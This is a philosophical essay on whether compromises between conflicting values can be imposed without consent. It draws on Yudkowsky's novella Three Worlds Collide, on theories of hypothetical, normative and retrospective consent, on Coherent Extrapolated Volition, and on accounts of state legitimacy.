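# Consent and the imposition of compromises between conflicting values

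## What does it mean to impose a compromise between values?

A compromise between values is an outcome in which each of several parties with different aims gets less than it wants so that the others get something. Most compromises rest on agreement, as when two political parties with different programmes form a coalition government. Others are imposed, as when a state passes one abortion law for citizens with opposite views and enforces it against those who reject it. Political philosophers have long asked what, if anything, makes this permissible. More recent writers on decision theory and the far future have asked the same question about parties outside any state, including civilisations too distant to contact, people not yet born and imagined alien species.

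Imposing an outcome on an agent means putting it into effect without the agent's agreement. The outcome may change the agent's surroundings, options or values. An agent can be a person, a people or a whole species, although treating a species as a single agent risks overlooking the disagreements within it.

### The Superhappies' bargain

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the question unusually sharply in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella serialised on a blog in early 2009. He said he wrote it to illustrate points about naturalistic metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are if nothing outside the natural world makes them true. In the story, an exploding star attracts ships from three starfaring species, one of them human, and each learns for the first time what the others value.

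The human crew calls the first aliens Babyeaters. In the opening part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist explains that the species used to spawn far more young than it could feed, and the tribes that ate most of their young did better. A parent may still spawn a hundred children, and one survives. The children can think and talk by the time the adults eat them, and they run away and protest. The killing became the centre of the Babyeaters' morality, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children", so they kept the practice even after technology let them prevent the surplus births.

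The Superhappies arrive last and are far more advanced than either of the others. They live for pleasure, and they feel the pain of others as their own. Their envoy, the Lady 3rd Kiritsugu, proposes to combine the utility functions of the three species and compromise between them "until we mutually satisfice", with compensation for every change that anyone demands. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. To satisfice is to reach a result that is good enough, as opposed to the best available. The terms are specific:

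| Species | What it would change | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat their young only before the young become self-aware; give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Two other civilisations that take up a version of their central practice |
| Humans | Give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles; have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they become sentient | An end to the suffering of Babyeater children; Superhappy art and humour; a gift that the Superhappies believe will deepen love |
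| Superhappies | Have extra infants and eat most of them, as the humans would; come to want more complex pleasures, so long as the total does not fall much; learn art and humour | An end to pain in both other species, and close contact with humans |

The Superhappies could have dictated all the terms, but they propose to alter themselves as well. Akon, the human commander, remarks that they have offered humanity more than humanity was going to offer the Babyeaters, and it seems to him that they would have proposed the same terms from a weaker position. But in the speech proposing these terms, the envoy also predicts that the Babyeaters will refuse and says that force will then be necessary. When a human officer refuses outright, a colleague replies that she does not think the Superhappies were giving them the option to refuse.

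The Babyeaters do refuse. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship, whose crew had held their fire when they first saw the humans. They then leave to transform the rest of the species, which they expect to finish within weeks. Akon says he is inclined to accept, but warns the envoy that he cannot speak for all humankind. She dismisses the warning, saying that he is not an exceptional decision-maker, so his choice is strong evidence of how other humans would choose.

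Yudkowsky wrote two endings, which diverge when the ship's Confessor, an officer responsible for the crew's sanity, draws a stun weapon. In the "Normal Ending" he stuns the pilot, who has lunged from his chair, and the bargain stands. The Superhappy fleet reaches Earth some weeks later. By then a quarter of the ship's crew have killed themselves, and on Earth many parents have died with their children, although the government tried to prevent it. In the "True Ending" the Confessor stuns Akon, whom he considers perfectly sane but too honest to break his word. The crew then flies back to Huygens, the colony through which the route to Earth passes, and makes its star explode. This cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity and kills fifteen billion people, who get less than four hours' warning. The star where the three species met survives, so the Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters.

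Readers disagree about which ending is better. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan wiki, one of the most common reactions is to prefer the ending in which humanity submits. The page defends this preference by arguing that people dread a life of pure pleasure because they imagine an idle one, whereas the Superhappies have friends, invent things and explore. This argument is about how good the outcome would be, and someone could accept all of it and still deny that the Superhappies had any right to bring the outcome about. Whether they had that right is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether it is morally permissible for a body to make and enforce decisions for others, as distinct from whether those decisions are good.

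The novella cannot show what is permissible, because Yudkowsky chose its facts, but the combination he chose is useful. The Superhappies are neither greedy nor deceitful, the suffering they want to end is real, and they give something in return for what they take. Most of the usual objections to conquest therefore do not apply, which leaves the objection that the Babyeaters refused.

### Combining values, and measuring gains

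Value aggregation is any procedure that takes the differing values of several agents and returns one ranking, goal or policy for all of them. Majority voting is a familiar example. Where each agent has a utility function, the simplest procedure is a weighted sum. Write *u*₁(*x*), *u*₂(*x*) and *u*₃(*x*) for the numbers that three parties give to an outcome *x*. The procedure picks the outcome with the highest value of

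*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*u*₃(*x*),

where the weights *w* fix how much each party counts. The weights matter a great deal, because utility has no natural unit. Multiply all of the Babyeaters' numbers by ten and they still rank every outcome exactly as before, yet their wishes now count ten times as much in the sum. (Adding the same constant to all their numbers makes no difference, since it raises every outcome equally.) Somebody has to settle the scales before the formula can give any answer. The envoy does not explain how the Superhappies settled theirs, or whether they used a sum at all.

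A combined ranking can guide only how the parties act, or it can also change what they value. Caspar Oesterheld, who writes on cooperation between civilisations that may never communicate, argues that each should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of the utility functions of all who cooperate. A civilisation that did this would act differently but could keep its original values. The Superhappies also combine values, but they want to alter the parties' minds so that each species comes to want part of what the others wanted.

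Whether a party gains or loses from a compromise depends on the baseline, the situation without the compromise that it is compared with, which bargaining theorists also call the disagreement point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Babyeaters rate a future in which they never met anyone at 10, the Superhappies' bargain at 4, and plain conquest, in which the Superhappies stop the eating and give nothing in return, at 0. For the Babyeaters, the bargain is a gain of 4 compared with conquest but a loss of 6 compared with no contact. The same terms may therefore count as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, under one baseline but not the other.

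Theorists have offered ways to define the baseline from the strategic situation, either as the best result a party can guarantee itself whatever the others do, or as the result when every party pursues its own aims and none can do better by changing course alone. The Superhappies can overpower the Babyeaters, so on either definition the Babyeaters' baseline is close to conquest, and almost any terms will look generous by comparison. Similarly, a robber's victim does better to hand over the wallet than to be shot. Measuring from no contact instead requires a moral judgement, beyond the strategic facts, about what each party was entitled to before the stronger one arrived.

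In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side takes everything. This argument is strongest when nobody knows who would win. A side that is certain to win easily has little to gain from sharing, and the Superhappies are close to this position. Judging by the story, they compromise because they care about the other species and about fairness, so the weaker parties depend on the Superhappies continuing to care.

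### What can be imposed

Some compromises settle something about the world that everyone shares. A country has one climate target, for example, and people who wanted a stricter or looser one must live under it too. In the novella, Babyeater children either go on dying in pain or they do not, and the outcome is the same for the Superhappies and the Babyeaters. The losers under such a compromise live in a world they did not choose, but they keep their opinions and can go on arguing for a reversal.

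Other compromises divide resources or options. Each party gets a territory, a budget or a list of permitted actions, and pursues its own aims within those limits. This works well when the parties care mostly about their own affairs. It would not satisfy the Superhappies, because what they cannot bear happens inside the Babyeaters' territory. The "True Ending" amounts to a division that the human crew imposes by force. The crew takes away the Superhappies' option of reaching Earth, which lets each side keep its way of life but kills many of the people of Huygens.

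The remaining possibility is to change the agents' own values, and most of the Superhappies' bargain is of this kind. It is the hardest to justify by the agent's own standards, and the reason does not depend on any particular moral theory. An agent judges a proposal by its current values. If its utility function *u* is replaced with *v*, it will work to maximise *v*, so wherever the two conflict, its future efforts will go against what it cares about now. A human being who is horrified at the thought of eating infants can foresee a later self who does it gladly. That gladness may count for something if the person cares about being content, but the person is horrified by the eating of infants, and the prospect of enjoying it does not remove that objection.

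Compensation also works differently when a compromise changes people's values. A farmer who loses a field can weigh the payment against the field using the same values as before the loss, but an altered human would weigh Superhappy art against the loss of pain and embarrassment with a mind that the Superhappies had partly designed. Someone whose values have been changed to fit the compromise also no longer wants to protest. In the "Normal Ending", as Akon waits for the fleet, he expects that the survivors will one day regret not having eaten the bodies of the infants who died, a regret that the people in the street below him would dread.

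An agent's current values can still favor changing them. A smoker may badly want to stop wanting cigarettes. An agent may also accept new values to gain something that matters more to it, as when Akon weighs losing part of human nature against saving the Babyeater children. He cannot understand the suicides, since death seems to him a larger change than anything the Superhappies intend. There is therefore a presumption against changing an agent's values unless the agent endorses the change under its current values, and a party that refuses has withheld that endorsement.

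Changing a single value can also go badly wrong, because the rest of the mind still responds in its old way. The psychologist in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* warns against even persuading the Babyeaters that they have done wrong. They have no concept of forgiveness and punish wrongdoers with death, so she expects they would exterminate themselves if convinced.

### How consent goes missing

Actual consent is agreement that someone gives, either in words (express consent) or by conduct that counts as agreement (tacit consent). Hypothetical consent is agreement that someone has not given but would give under stated conditions, for example with full information. Retrospective consent is approval given after the act.

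Akon gives express consent, but only for himself. The envoy treats his answer as showing what humanity would decide, so she infers hypothetical consent from one person's answer. Both endings count against her inference. In one, large numbers of people prefer death to the bargain, and in the other, Akon's own officers undo it within hours. If the transformed humans later approved, their consent would be retrospective, and it is far from clear that approval counts when it comes from minds altered to give it. Even Akon's own consent is doubtful, because he gives it to a power that his crew cannot resist and that, as far as they can tell, would not have accepted a refusal. Agreement under those conditions may be only a recognition that resistance is useless.

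Consent can be absent for different reasons, and the reason affects what someone imposing a compromise would have to justify. The Babyeaters know the terms and reject them, so anyone who imposes the compromise anyway must explain why their considered refusal does not settle the matter.

Many others in the story could have been asked but were not, usually for lack of time. Nobody consults the people of Earth before Akon replies, or the people of Huygens before the Confessor decides to destroy their star. The envoy presses Akon to hurry because children are dying while he thinks. Such urgency can excuse a short consultation, perhaps even none, but the excuse weakens as soon as there is time to ask.

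Some parties cannot be asked for their consent. The distant civilisations in Oesterheld's proposal may be beyond the reach of any signal, and people who do not yet exist cannot answer. A rule that always required actual consent would forbid every policy that affects these parties, including leaving things as they are. The only alternative is hypothetical consent, and the danger is that whoever appeals to it also decides what they would agree to.

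These reasons can apply to the same group. Babyeater children plainly refuse to be eaten, but nobody asks them about the Superhappies' terms, and most of those who would benefit have not been born. The adults who reject the bargain are therefore defending a practice that they impose on others without consent. An appeal to consent supports both the adults' objection to the Superhappies' terms and the children's objection to being eaten. It is also a problem for the human crew, who had considered forcing the Babyeaters to change before learning that a stronger species meant to change humans too.

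The main positions on imposed compromise differ over what can substitute for the parties' consent. On the strictest view, nothing can, and a compromise without free and actual consent is conquest, however fair its terms. On a more permissive view, it is enough that a party would agree if it were better informed, at least when no one can ask it. Others argue that a fair procedure may bind those who lose under it, as a legitimate state binds citizens who voted against a law. Some consequentialists cite the gains that Tomasik describes and argue that ending a destructive conflict can justify terms that one side rejects. Defenders of separate spheres would let each party live by its own values and permit force only to protect those whom a party harms against their will. Sceptics doubt that any procedure for combining values is neutral enough to give one party authority over another, and regard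 an imposed compromise as the will of whoever is strong enough to enforce it.

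## Does it count that people would agree, or will agree afterwards?

A patient arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent to give one, but it seems permissible to go ahead because she would surely agree if she were awake. The philosopher David Enoch (2017) discusses this case alongside two others in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. In one, a traveller is about to cross a bridge that she does not know is unsafe, and a bystander who does not speak her language holds her back without her consent. In the other, a citizen has never agreed to obey the state, and the state's defenders reply that he would have agreed if he had been rational. All three cases involve hypothetical consent, but each requires us to imagine a bigger change in the person than the one before. The patient only has to wake up and the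 traveller only has to learn one fact, but the citizen has to become rational, and people disagree about what that involves.

### A contract that nobody made

The best-known objection to appeals to hypothetical consent comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defended his principles of justice as the ones people would choose in an "original position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows their place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) illustrates the objection with a garden. If she agrees to pay someone 25 dollars to weed it, he may demand the money once he has done the work. But if he weeds it without asking, he has no claim on her money, even if he is right that she would have agreed.

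Dworkin also observed that there must be reasons why a person would have agreed, and that these may be enough to justify the rule without any mention of agreement. Enoch turns this thought into what he calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
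3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

If the argument succeeds, saying that the Babyeaters would accept the Superhappies' terms if they understood them better adds nothing to saying that the terms are good. The two species already disagree about whether the terms are good.

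Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 and rejects step 5. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. When a biologist explains an effect by the substance's solubility, naming the particular structure would make the explanation less informative, since another structure would have done as well. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, blind trust in doctors, love for her family or a desire to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctors do not need to know which. She would say yes in each case, and that shared fact may be what makes the treatment permissible.

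He supports this with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Even if survival would be equally good for both women, treating one seems morally different from treating the other, and the obvious way to describe the difference is that only one of them would consent. The reply works best when the imagined change is small. Asking what someone would accept if he were rational is close to asking what there is good reason to accept, so the Transitivity Argument keeps much of its force in the citizen's case.

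### Justified principles and the right to enforce them

In *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy*, Stark agrees with Dworkin that hypothetical consent creates no obligation, but she thinks that it can show a principle to be justified, and that most theories in Rawls's tradition need it only for that purpose. Her example is the card game Hearts. If two players agree before the deal that nobody can play a heart on the first trick, a player who then does so acts unfairly. If they made no such agreement, neither can insist on the rule halfway through the game by saying that the other would have accepted it. But if the other would have accepted it, that does show that the rule is reasonable for people who want a game of skill, since it makes the game depend more on skill.

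This defence gives little help to anyone who wants to impose terms. On Stark's account, a state may force citizens to follow a justified rule only if they have an obligation to follow it, and that obligation needs its own source. Rawls found one in a natural duty to support just institutions. But he argued for this duty on the grounds that people in the original position would choose it, so the permission to enforce still rests indirectly on a choice that nobody made. Stark does not see this as a problem, because she thinks a hypothetical choice can give people a reason to follow a moral principle voluntarily. A critic can fairly reply that people who are forced to follow a principle are not following it voluntarily.

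Stark is clear that if a woman is awake and refuses surgery, but is operated on anyway, she has not undergone it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it. At most, then, the Superhappies could use Stark's theory to argue that the Babyeaters have reason to accept the terms.

Even that depends on how one describes the imagined chooser. Stark admits that people can dispute whether the ideal card player wants a game of skill or chance, and that the description determines which rules count as fair. This is a serious weakness when the parties' values conflict. An idealised Babyeater would reject the terms if it still believed that eating children is good. It might accept them if it had stopped believing this, but then whoever imagined it has already removed the value in dispute.

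### Having the final say, and living by one's commitments

Enoch's own theory starts by asking why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because only actual water quenches thirst. Whether hypothetical consent is equally useless depends on what consent is for. Enoch thinks consent protects autonomy, and that "autonomy" covers two different concerns.

Enoch calls one of these concerns sovereignty, which means having the final say over something. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner even when he insists. She has overridden his decision about what to eat, even though no deep conviction of his is at stake. The other concern, non-alienation, is that a person's life should follow the commitments she regards as her own. A man who dreads needles may wish to be rid of his dread, whereas the Christian Scientist endorses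 her refusal of treatment and regards it as part of who she is. Treating her despite that refusal is, in Enoch's words, "an assault on her very self".

He uses five patients to separate the two concerns:

| Patient | Answer to the transfusion | Does treatment override a decision? | Does treatment violate a deep commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would say yes | No | No |
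| Unconscious, dreads needles | Would say no | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would say no | No | Yes |
| Awake, dreads needles | Says no | Yes | No |
| Awake Christian Scientist | Says no | Yes | Yes |

Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the first two patients in the table. He is unsure about the others, but he is confident that treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the man who dreads needles, whether they are awake or not. The second patient would refuse, yet it still seems permissible to treat him. So when someone cannot be asked, the commitments he would stand by matter more than what he would say. These can conflict even in a believer. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have lost his nerve and begged for the blood, and he admits that he does not know what the doctors should do.

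Hypothetical consent can sometimes meet the concern about commitments, but not the concern about the final say. If a decision is someone's to make and she has made it, what she would have decided under other conditions doesn't matter. Consent to sex is the clearest case, since no claim about what a person would have wanted can make up for her refusal. Enoch thinks politics is similar. A dictator who governed exactly in line with everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator, although this would count in favour of his policies. Enoch concludes that hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority are "hopeless", a much harsher verdict than Stark's.

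By this standard the Babyeaters are like the patient in the last row of the table, because they are awake and refuse, and the practice they defend is the centre of their morality. But the patient decides about her own blood and the diner about his own salt, while the Babyeaters claim the final say over whether their children live. A right to the final say on one's own affairs does not obviously extend that far. Their refusal therefore counts heavily against altering their minds, but much less against stopping them from killing.

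### When refusing is wrong

David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that the important question is what a person ought to agree to, a view he calls normative consent. If it would be wrong for her to refuse to put herself under an authority, her refusal is void, and she has the same duty to obey as if she had agreed. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash and tells the passengers how to help the injured. A passenger who objects that he never agreed to take orders still has a duty to follow them.

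Of the theories discussed so far, this is the only one designed to deal with a person who is awake and says no. Enoch points out that it is also the most exposed to the Transitivity Argument. Whatever makes the refusal wrong, such as the injured passengers' need for help, seems able to explain the duty without any imaginary agreement. Gopal Sreenivasan raised a similar objection, and Estlund published a reply. The theory has limits in any case. Even if refusing sex were somehow wrong, the refusal would still be valid, and a duty to obey the flight attendant does not by itself permit her to do whatever she likes to a passenger's body.

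Normative consent is attractive in the aeroplane case because everyone there can see why the injured matter, but it is much less useful between parties whose values conflict. The Superhappies would think it wrong to refuse a bargain that ends the suffering of billions of children, while the Babyeaters would think it wrong to accept one. Someone must decide which of them is right before declaring the refusal void, and once that is decided, the appeal to consent adds nothing.

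### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed applying hypothetical reasoning to all of humanity at once. He asked what a superintelligent machine, far more capable than any human, should do if its builders could give it any goal. His answer, known as CEV, was that it should act on what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer developing in one another's company, insofar as those wishes agree.

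Yudkowsky's notion of volition is simple in easy cases. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but defeat his purpose, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Like Enoch, who discounts the dread of needles, he sets aside desires that a person disowns. But CEV also adds convictions that the person does not yet hold.

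The machine would model each person's mind and work out how their wishes would change if they had more knowledge, more thought and the kind of character they hope to have. It would track how uncertain the result was, how far it contradicted itself and how hard it would be to explain to the actual person, which Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. It would then look for places where many people's volitions agree strongly and few oppose them. A strong and clear preference in 10 per cent of people might outweigh a faint and confused one in 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on Arbital, a wiki about the design of safe AI, gives three conditions: people would know everything the machine knew, would consider all the arguments as fast as the machine could, and would know themselves perfectly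 and have better self-control.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to need stronger grounds for doing things than for preventing them. If people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that no one alive can understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, but it might be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He also wanted the machine to leave people's options open where extrapolation gives no clear answer. Arbital illustrates this approach with pizza. Nearly everyone would want a machine to keep them from being killed, but there may be no topping they would all agree on, so the machine should prevent the killing and not choose the toppings.

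This restraint makes CEV look much less like conquest than the Superhappies' bargain does, but it is not neutral in every conflict. If one group's volition is to end a practice and another's is to continue it, a machine that does not intervene lets the practice continue to harm its victims. In the same essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt his detailed rules about how much agreement the machine should require, because a strict requirement could make it too hard for people to correct the programmers' mistakes.

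### Agreeing on a method before seeing the result

CEV's strongest claim to rest on consent is that people with different values could agree to the method in advance. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither wants a machine that assumes the other's figure or one halfway between, but both could accept a machine that weighs the evidence by sound rules, since each expects those rules to favour the truth. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building an AI and honestly feared making a mistake, and what advice they would give him. Neither side would program the AI with the other's doctrine, but each might agree to have it extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, in the hope that the result would show who had been wrong.

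The physicists have a correct answer to find, but people with different values may not, and Arbital acknowledges that their extrapolated volitions may conflict. It argues that before anyone knows the outcome, no one can give the others a good reason to favor his own wishes, so extrapolating everyone's is the obvious option to agree on. A reader's comment beneath the page disputes this, arguing that equal weight for every living person is only one proposal among many and would take influence away from the researchers, investors and officials whose cooperation the project needs. Someone who is powerful now might prefer weights that reflect present influence, and would have an argument for them.

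If people did agree, their consent would be actual, like that of card players who settle the rules before the deal. It would bind only those who gave it, and would bind them best if nobody yet knew the outcome. Arbital remarks that agreement is easier if the machine has not yet produced an answer, or if it does not reveal the answer, but these situations are different. Two people who bet on a coin before the toss both know what they are risking. A person who bets after the other side has seen the coin has not consented to the same thing, even if she feels just as willing. For everyone who never took part, including anyone who rejects the method itself, appealing to CEV again means appealing to an agreement they did not make.

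### What authority does an idealised self have?

Yudkowsky says that the output of CEV would have "no moral authority". Nobody would have a duty to adopt the opinions that the machine predicted for them. He accepts, however, that the machine could still coerce people who disagreed, though a later version would let the project's contributors reject the outcome. This power to coerce raises the question of what could entitle the machine to act against someone who is awake and refuses.

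Yudkowsky thinks that between human beings, if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. His reasons are that people predict one another's wishes badly and that evolution has left them too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their supposed good. He adds that different precautions apply to a machine, presumably because it might lack both faults. He imagines giving Fred a genie that would explain why a wish was deadly, then grant it anyway once Fred told it to be quiet, and he compares that to murder. But someone who withholds such a genie imposes nothing on Fred and leaves him as he was, so the example does not show that a machine may act on Fred against his will. If Enoch is right about sovereignty, the objection to overriding Fred would remain even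 if the machine were never wrong about him.

The philosopher Jean Hampton charged theories of hypothetical consent with Platonism. In Plato's *Republic*, philosophers have the right to rule because they know what is good, not because anyone has agreed to it. If idealised people would choose certain principles because the principles are just, then justice gives the principles their authority and the choice adds nothing. Stark answers that in theories like Rawls's, principles are just because idealised people would choose them. A defender of CEV can say something similar. The machine would use no standard from outside humanity, because it would begin with each person's own mind and follow that person's own hopes for improvement. The charge still has some force, though, because the actual person cannot check the result, so to her it would be much like an order from a philosopher-king. Yudkowsky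 concedes that the programmers' definition of volition could make a large difference to the outcome, and that a person would find her own volition incomprehensible if it were extrapolated far enough.

David Sobel questioned whether an idealised self is a good judge even of what would benefit the actual one. He was criticising ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists such theories among CEV's closest relatives. Sobel doubted that one mind could know from the inside every life a person might lead. Part of the experience of living in an isolated religious community, for example, may be never having known the alternatives, and an adviser who has sampled them all cannot recover that. He also worried that a perfected adviser might see the actual person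 roughly as people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. In another comment on Arbital's CEV page, a reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources, so that it would see her as misinformed but not hopeless. That would help with the second worry but rule out most of the extrapolation that CEV calls for.

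An idealised self might also tell others to respect the actual self's refusal. Enoch suggests asking what a person's idealised self would want done to her given that she has said no. For sex, the answer is plainly that others should leave her alone, because having the final say is one of the things people care about most deeply. Yudkowsky allows for the same result on a larger scale. He thinks that if a machine found that people would not want their extrapolated volitions put into effect, it should replace itself with something they did want, or shut down.

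A prediction that someone would come to agree still has the authority of good advice. If a trustworthy predictor told a woman that after long thought she would come to oppose a practice she now defends, she would have a strong reason to think again. For a patient who cannot speak, such a prediction may be the best guide available. When a person can answer, others can tell her the prediction, but it does not by itself allow them to overrule her answer.

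### Approval that comes later

People who impose something often say that the other side will thank them later. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay "Paternalism" treated this as a real kind of justification for interfering with someone for their own good. Parents who restrict a child rely on what he called future-oriented consent, the expectation that the child will later welcome the restriction. Rosemary Carter added the necessary limit that approval cannot justify an intervention that produced it. Otherwise a kidnapper could justify a kidnapping by brainwashing the victim into approving of it.

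Another problem with retrospective consent is that it does not exist yet when somebody acts, so the decision rests on a prediction, as it does with hypothetical consent. Enoch's examples also suggest that later approval does not settle how wrong it is to treat someone against their will. The man who dreads needles may be glad afterwards that the doctors treated him despite his protests. A Christian Scientist might be glad too, if her religion forbade her to accept blood but did not count having received it as a misfortune, yet treating her still seems worse. Later gratitude is more useful as evidence of what a person cared about all along, unless someone has changed what she cares about.

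When a compromise alters its parties' values, they may agree to it only afterwards. For any outcome, however terrible, there is a utility function *v* that ranks it above every alternative. If replacing a person's utility function *u* with *v* and then asking her opinion could justify what had happened to her, anything could be justified. Arbital makes a related point about a pill that causes whoever takes it to think that murdering children is right. The pill would change the person's opinion, but the murders would be as wrong as before, and nobody deciding whether to take it should be reassured that she will approve afterwards.

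Disregarding everyone whose values have changed would go too far, however. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Many would have been appalled to see slavery gone, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Their descendants approve of these things, partly because they grew up after the change. Few people today would give the Americans of 1800 a veto for that reason.

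Whether approval counts depends on how it came about. Arbital would count changes of mind that come from learning facts, weighing arguments or understanding oneself better. It excludes arguments that work by "hacking" the brain, and it leaves the distinction between the two to standards that people would themselves endorse. So the test is whether the person, before the change, would have recognised it as a way of learning. Upbringing is a difficult case, because it always helps to produce the approval that parents hope for. But a small child, unlike an adult or a civilisation, has few settled convictions to override.

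The Superhappies' bargain fails this test where it alters adults who have refused. An altered Babyeater would approve of its new way of life because of a preference the Superhappies gave it. A child saved from being eaten would also be glad, but because of a wish to live that it had before the Superhappies arrived.

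## If states may bind dissenters, may a procedure that combines values do so too?

Every state enforces its laws on people who never agreed to them. Pacifists pay for the army, and the police fine drivers who voted against the speed limit. Most people think a decent state may do this, so they must also think that something can take the place of consent. That substitute might also justify binding people to the result of a procedure for combining values, even if they reject it. Philosophers have given several incompatible explanations of why a state may bind dissenters, and some apply more widely outside the state than others.

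They also mean different things by a state's authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes three senses. A state may merely be justified in using force, it may also be able to give people duties, or it may have a right to rule, so that its citizens owe it their obedience. An army that occupies a country after a just war may have authority only in the first sense. It may enforce a curfew, but the inhabitants may have no duty to keep it and may even be justified in trying to escape. Similarly, if the Superhappies may stop the Babyeaters from killing their children, it does not follow that the Babyeaters must obey them in anything else.

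### Consent by staying

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. When they agree to form a political society, they give the majority the power to decide for everyone, because a society in which each member kept a veto would soon dissolve. Locke relied on tacit consent to bind people who never expressly agreed. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or just travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so. Harvard's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on justice, applies this reasoning to taxes, so that people who choose to live in a society tacitly consent to the taxes a majority passes, even ones they oppose.

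David Hume attacked this view in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). Notes from Pomona College separate two arguments in his reply. First, most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, so it would be absurd to infer that they chose something they believe was never up to them. Second, a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot really leave. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man on a ship freely accepts the captain's rule, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left.

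Hume thought people should obey governments because society could not last long without them. He suggests that early chieftains gained power because people found their interventions useful, and that obedience then became a habit (Hume Texts Online). He thought promises also bind people because they are useful, so basing the duty to obey on an imaginary promise adds nothing.

Tacit consent can still be real. If the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, those present have agreed, provided they knew what silence would mean and could have objected without serious consequences. Living in a state rarely meets these conditions, and living under a compromise that covered all of humanity would meet them even less often, since nobody could refuse it by moving elsewhere.

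### Paying for what others provide

In 1955 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered an explanation that does not depend on agreement. When people cooperate under rules that limit what each may do, those who keep the rules have a right to the same restraint from others who benefit. A tax evader uses roads and courts that other people pay for, and he wrongs them by not paying his share, whether or not he ever promised to pay it.

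In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected with the example of a public-address system. A woman's 364 neighbours find one and decide to use it for public entertainment, each taking a day to play records and tell stories. She sometimes opens her window and enjoys it. After 138 days her turn comes. Nozick denied that she has to give up a day, even if the entertainment has been worth that much to her. Otherwise people could impose obligations on anyone by giving them benefits they hadn't asked for.

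A. John Simmons, a political philosopher in Locke's tradition, distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. The woman in Nozick's example would have to stop her ears to avoid the broadcasts. People receive national defence in the same way, so Hart's principle gives many of them no duty to pay for it. George Klosko replied that some goods, such as defence against invasion, are so important that we may presume everyone wants them.

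Klosko's reply helps justify a state's authority over citizens who all want to stay alive and safe. It does much less to justify imposing a compromise on parties who disagree about what counts as a benefit. A Babyeater who wants none of what the Superhappies offer has received no benefit that obliges him to give something in return, however generous the Superhappies think their offer is.

### Authority as a service

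Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified when it helps people to follow reasons they already have. Drivers have good reason to avoid collisions, and they do this better by obeying traffic lights than by judging each junction themselves. Such a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, much as a promise does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone promises to do something for a friend and then sees a more pleasant way to spend the time. Most people think he should not even weigh the pleasure against the promise.

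On Raz's account, a government can have authority over one person and lack it over another. Its rules on the safety of medicines may bind most citizens but not a pharmacologist who knows more than the regulators. Raz later added that authority extends only to matters on which it is better to be right than to decide for oneself. An adviser might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but she still has good reason to choose for herself.

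This view suits Yudkowsky's CEV, since a machine that extrapolated people's volitions well might serve their reasons better than they could themselves. But when values conflict, it matters which reasons people have. If a Babyeater's reasons come from its own values, a compromise serves those reasons only where fighting on would serve them worse. If everyone has a reason not to eat children, whatever they value, then obeying the Superhappies would help the Babyeaters do what they ought to do. The case for imposing the ban would then depend on whether that moral claim is true, and the procedure that combined the values would add nothing to it.

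### An equal say

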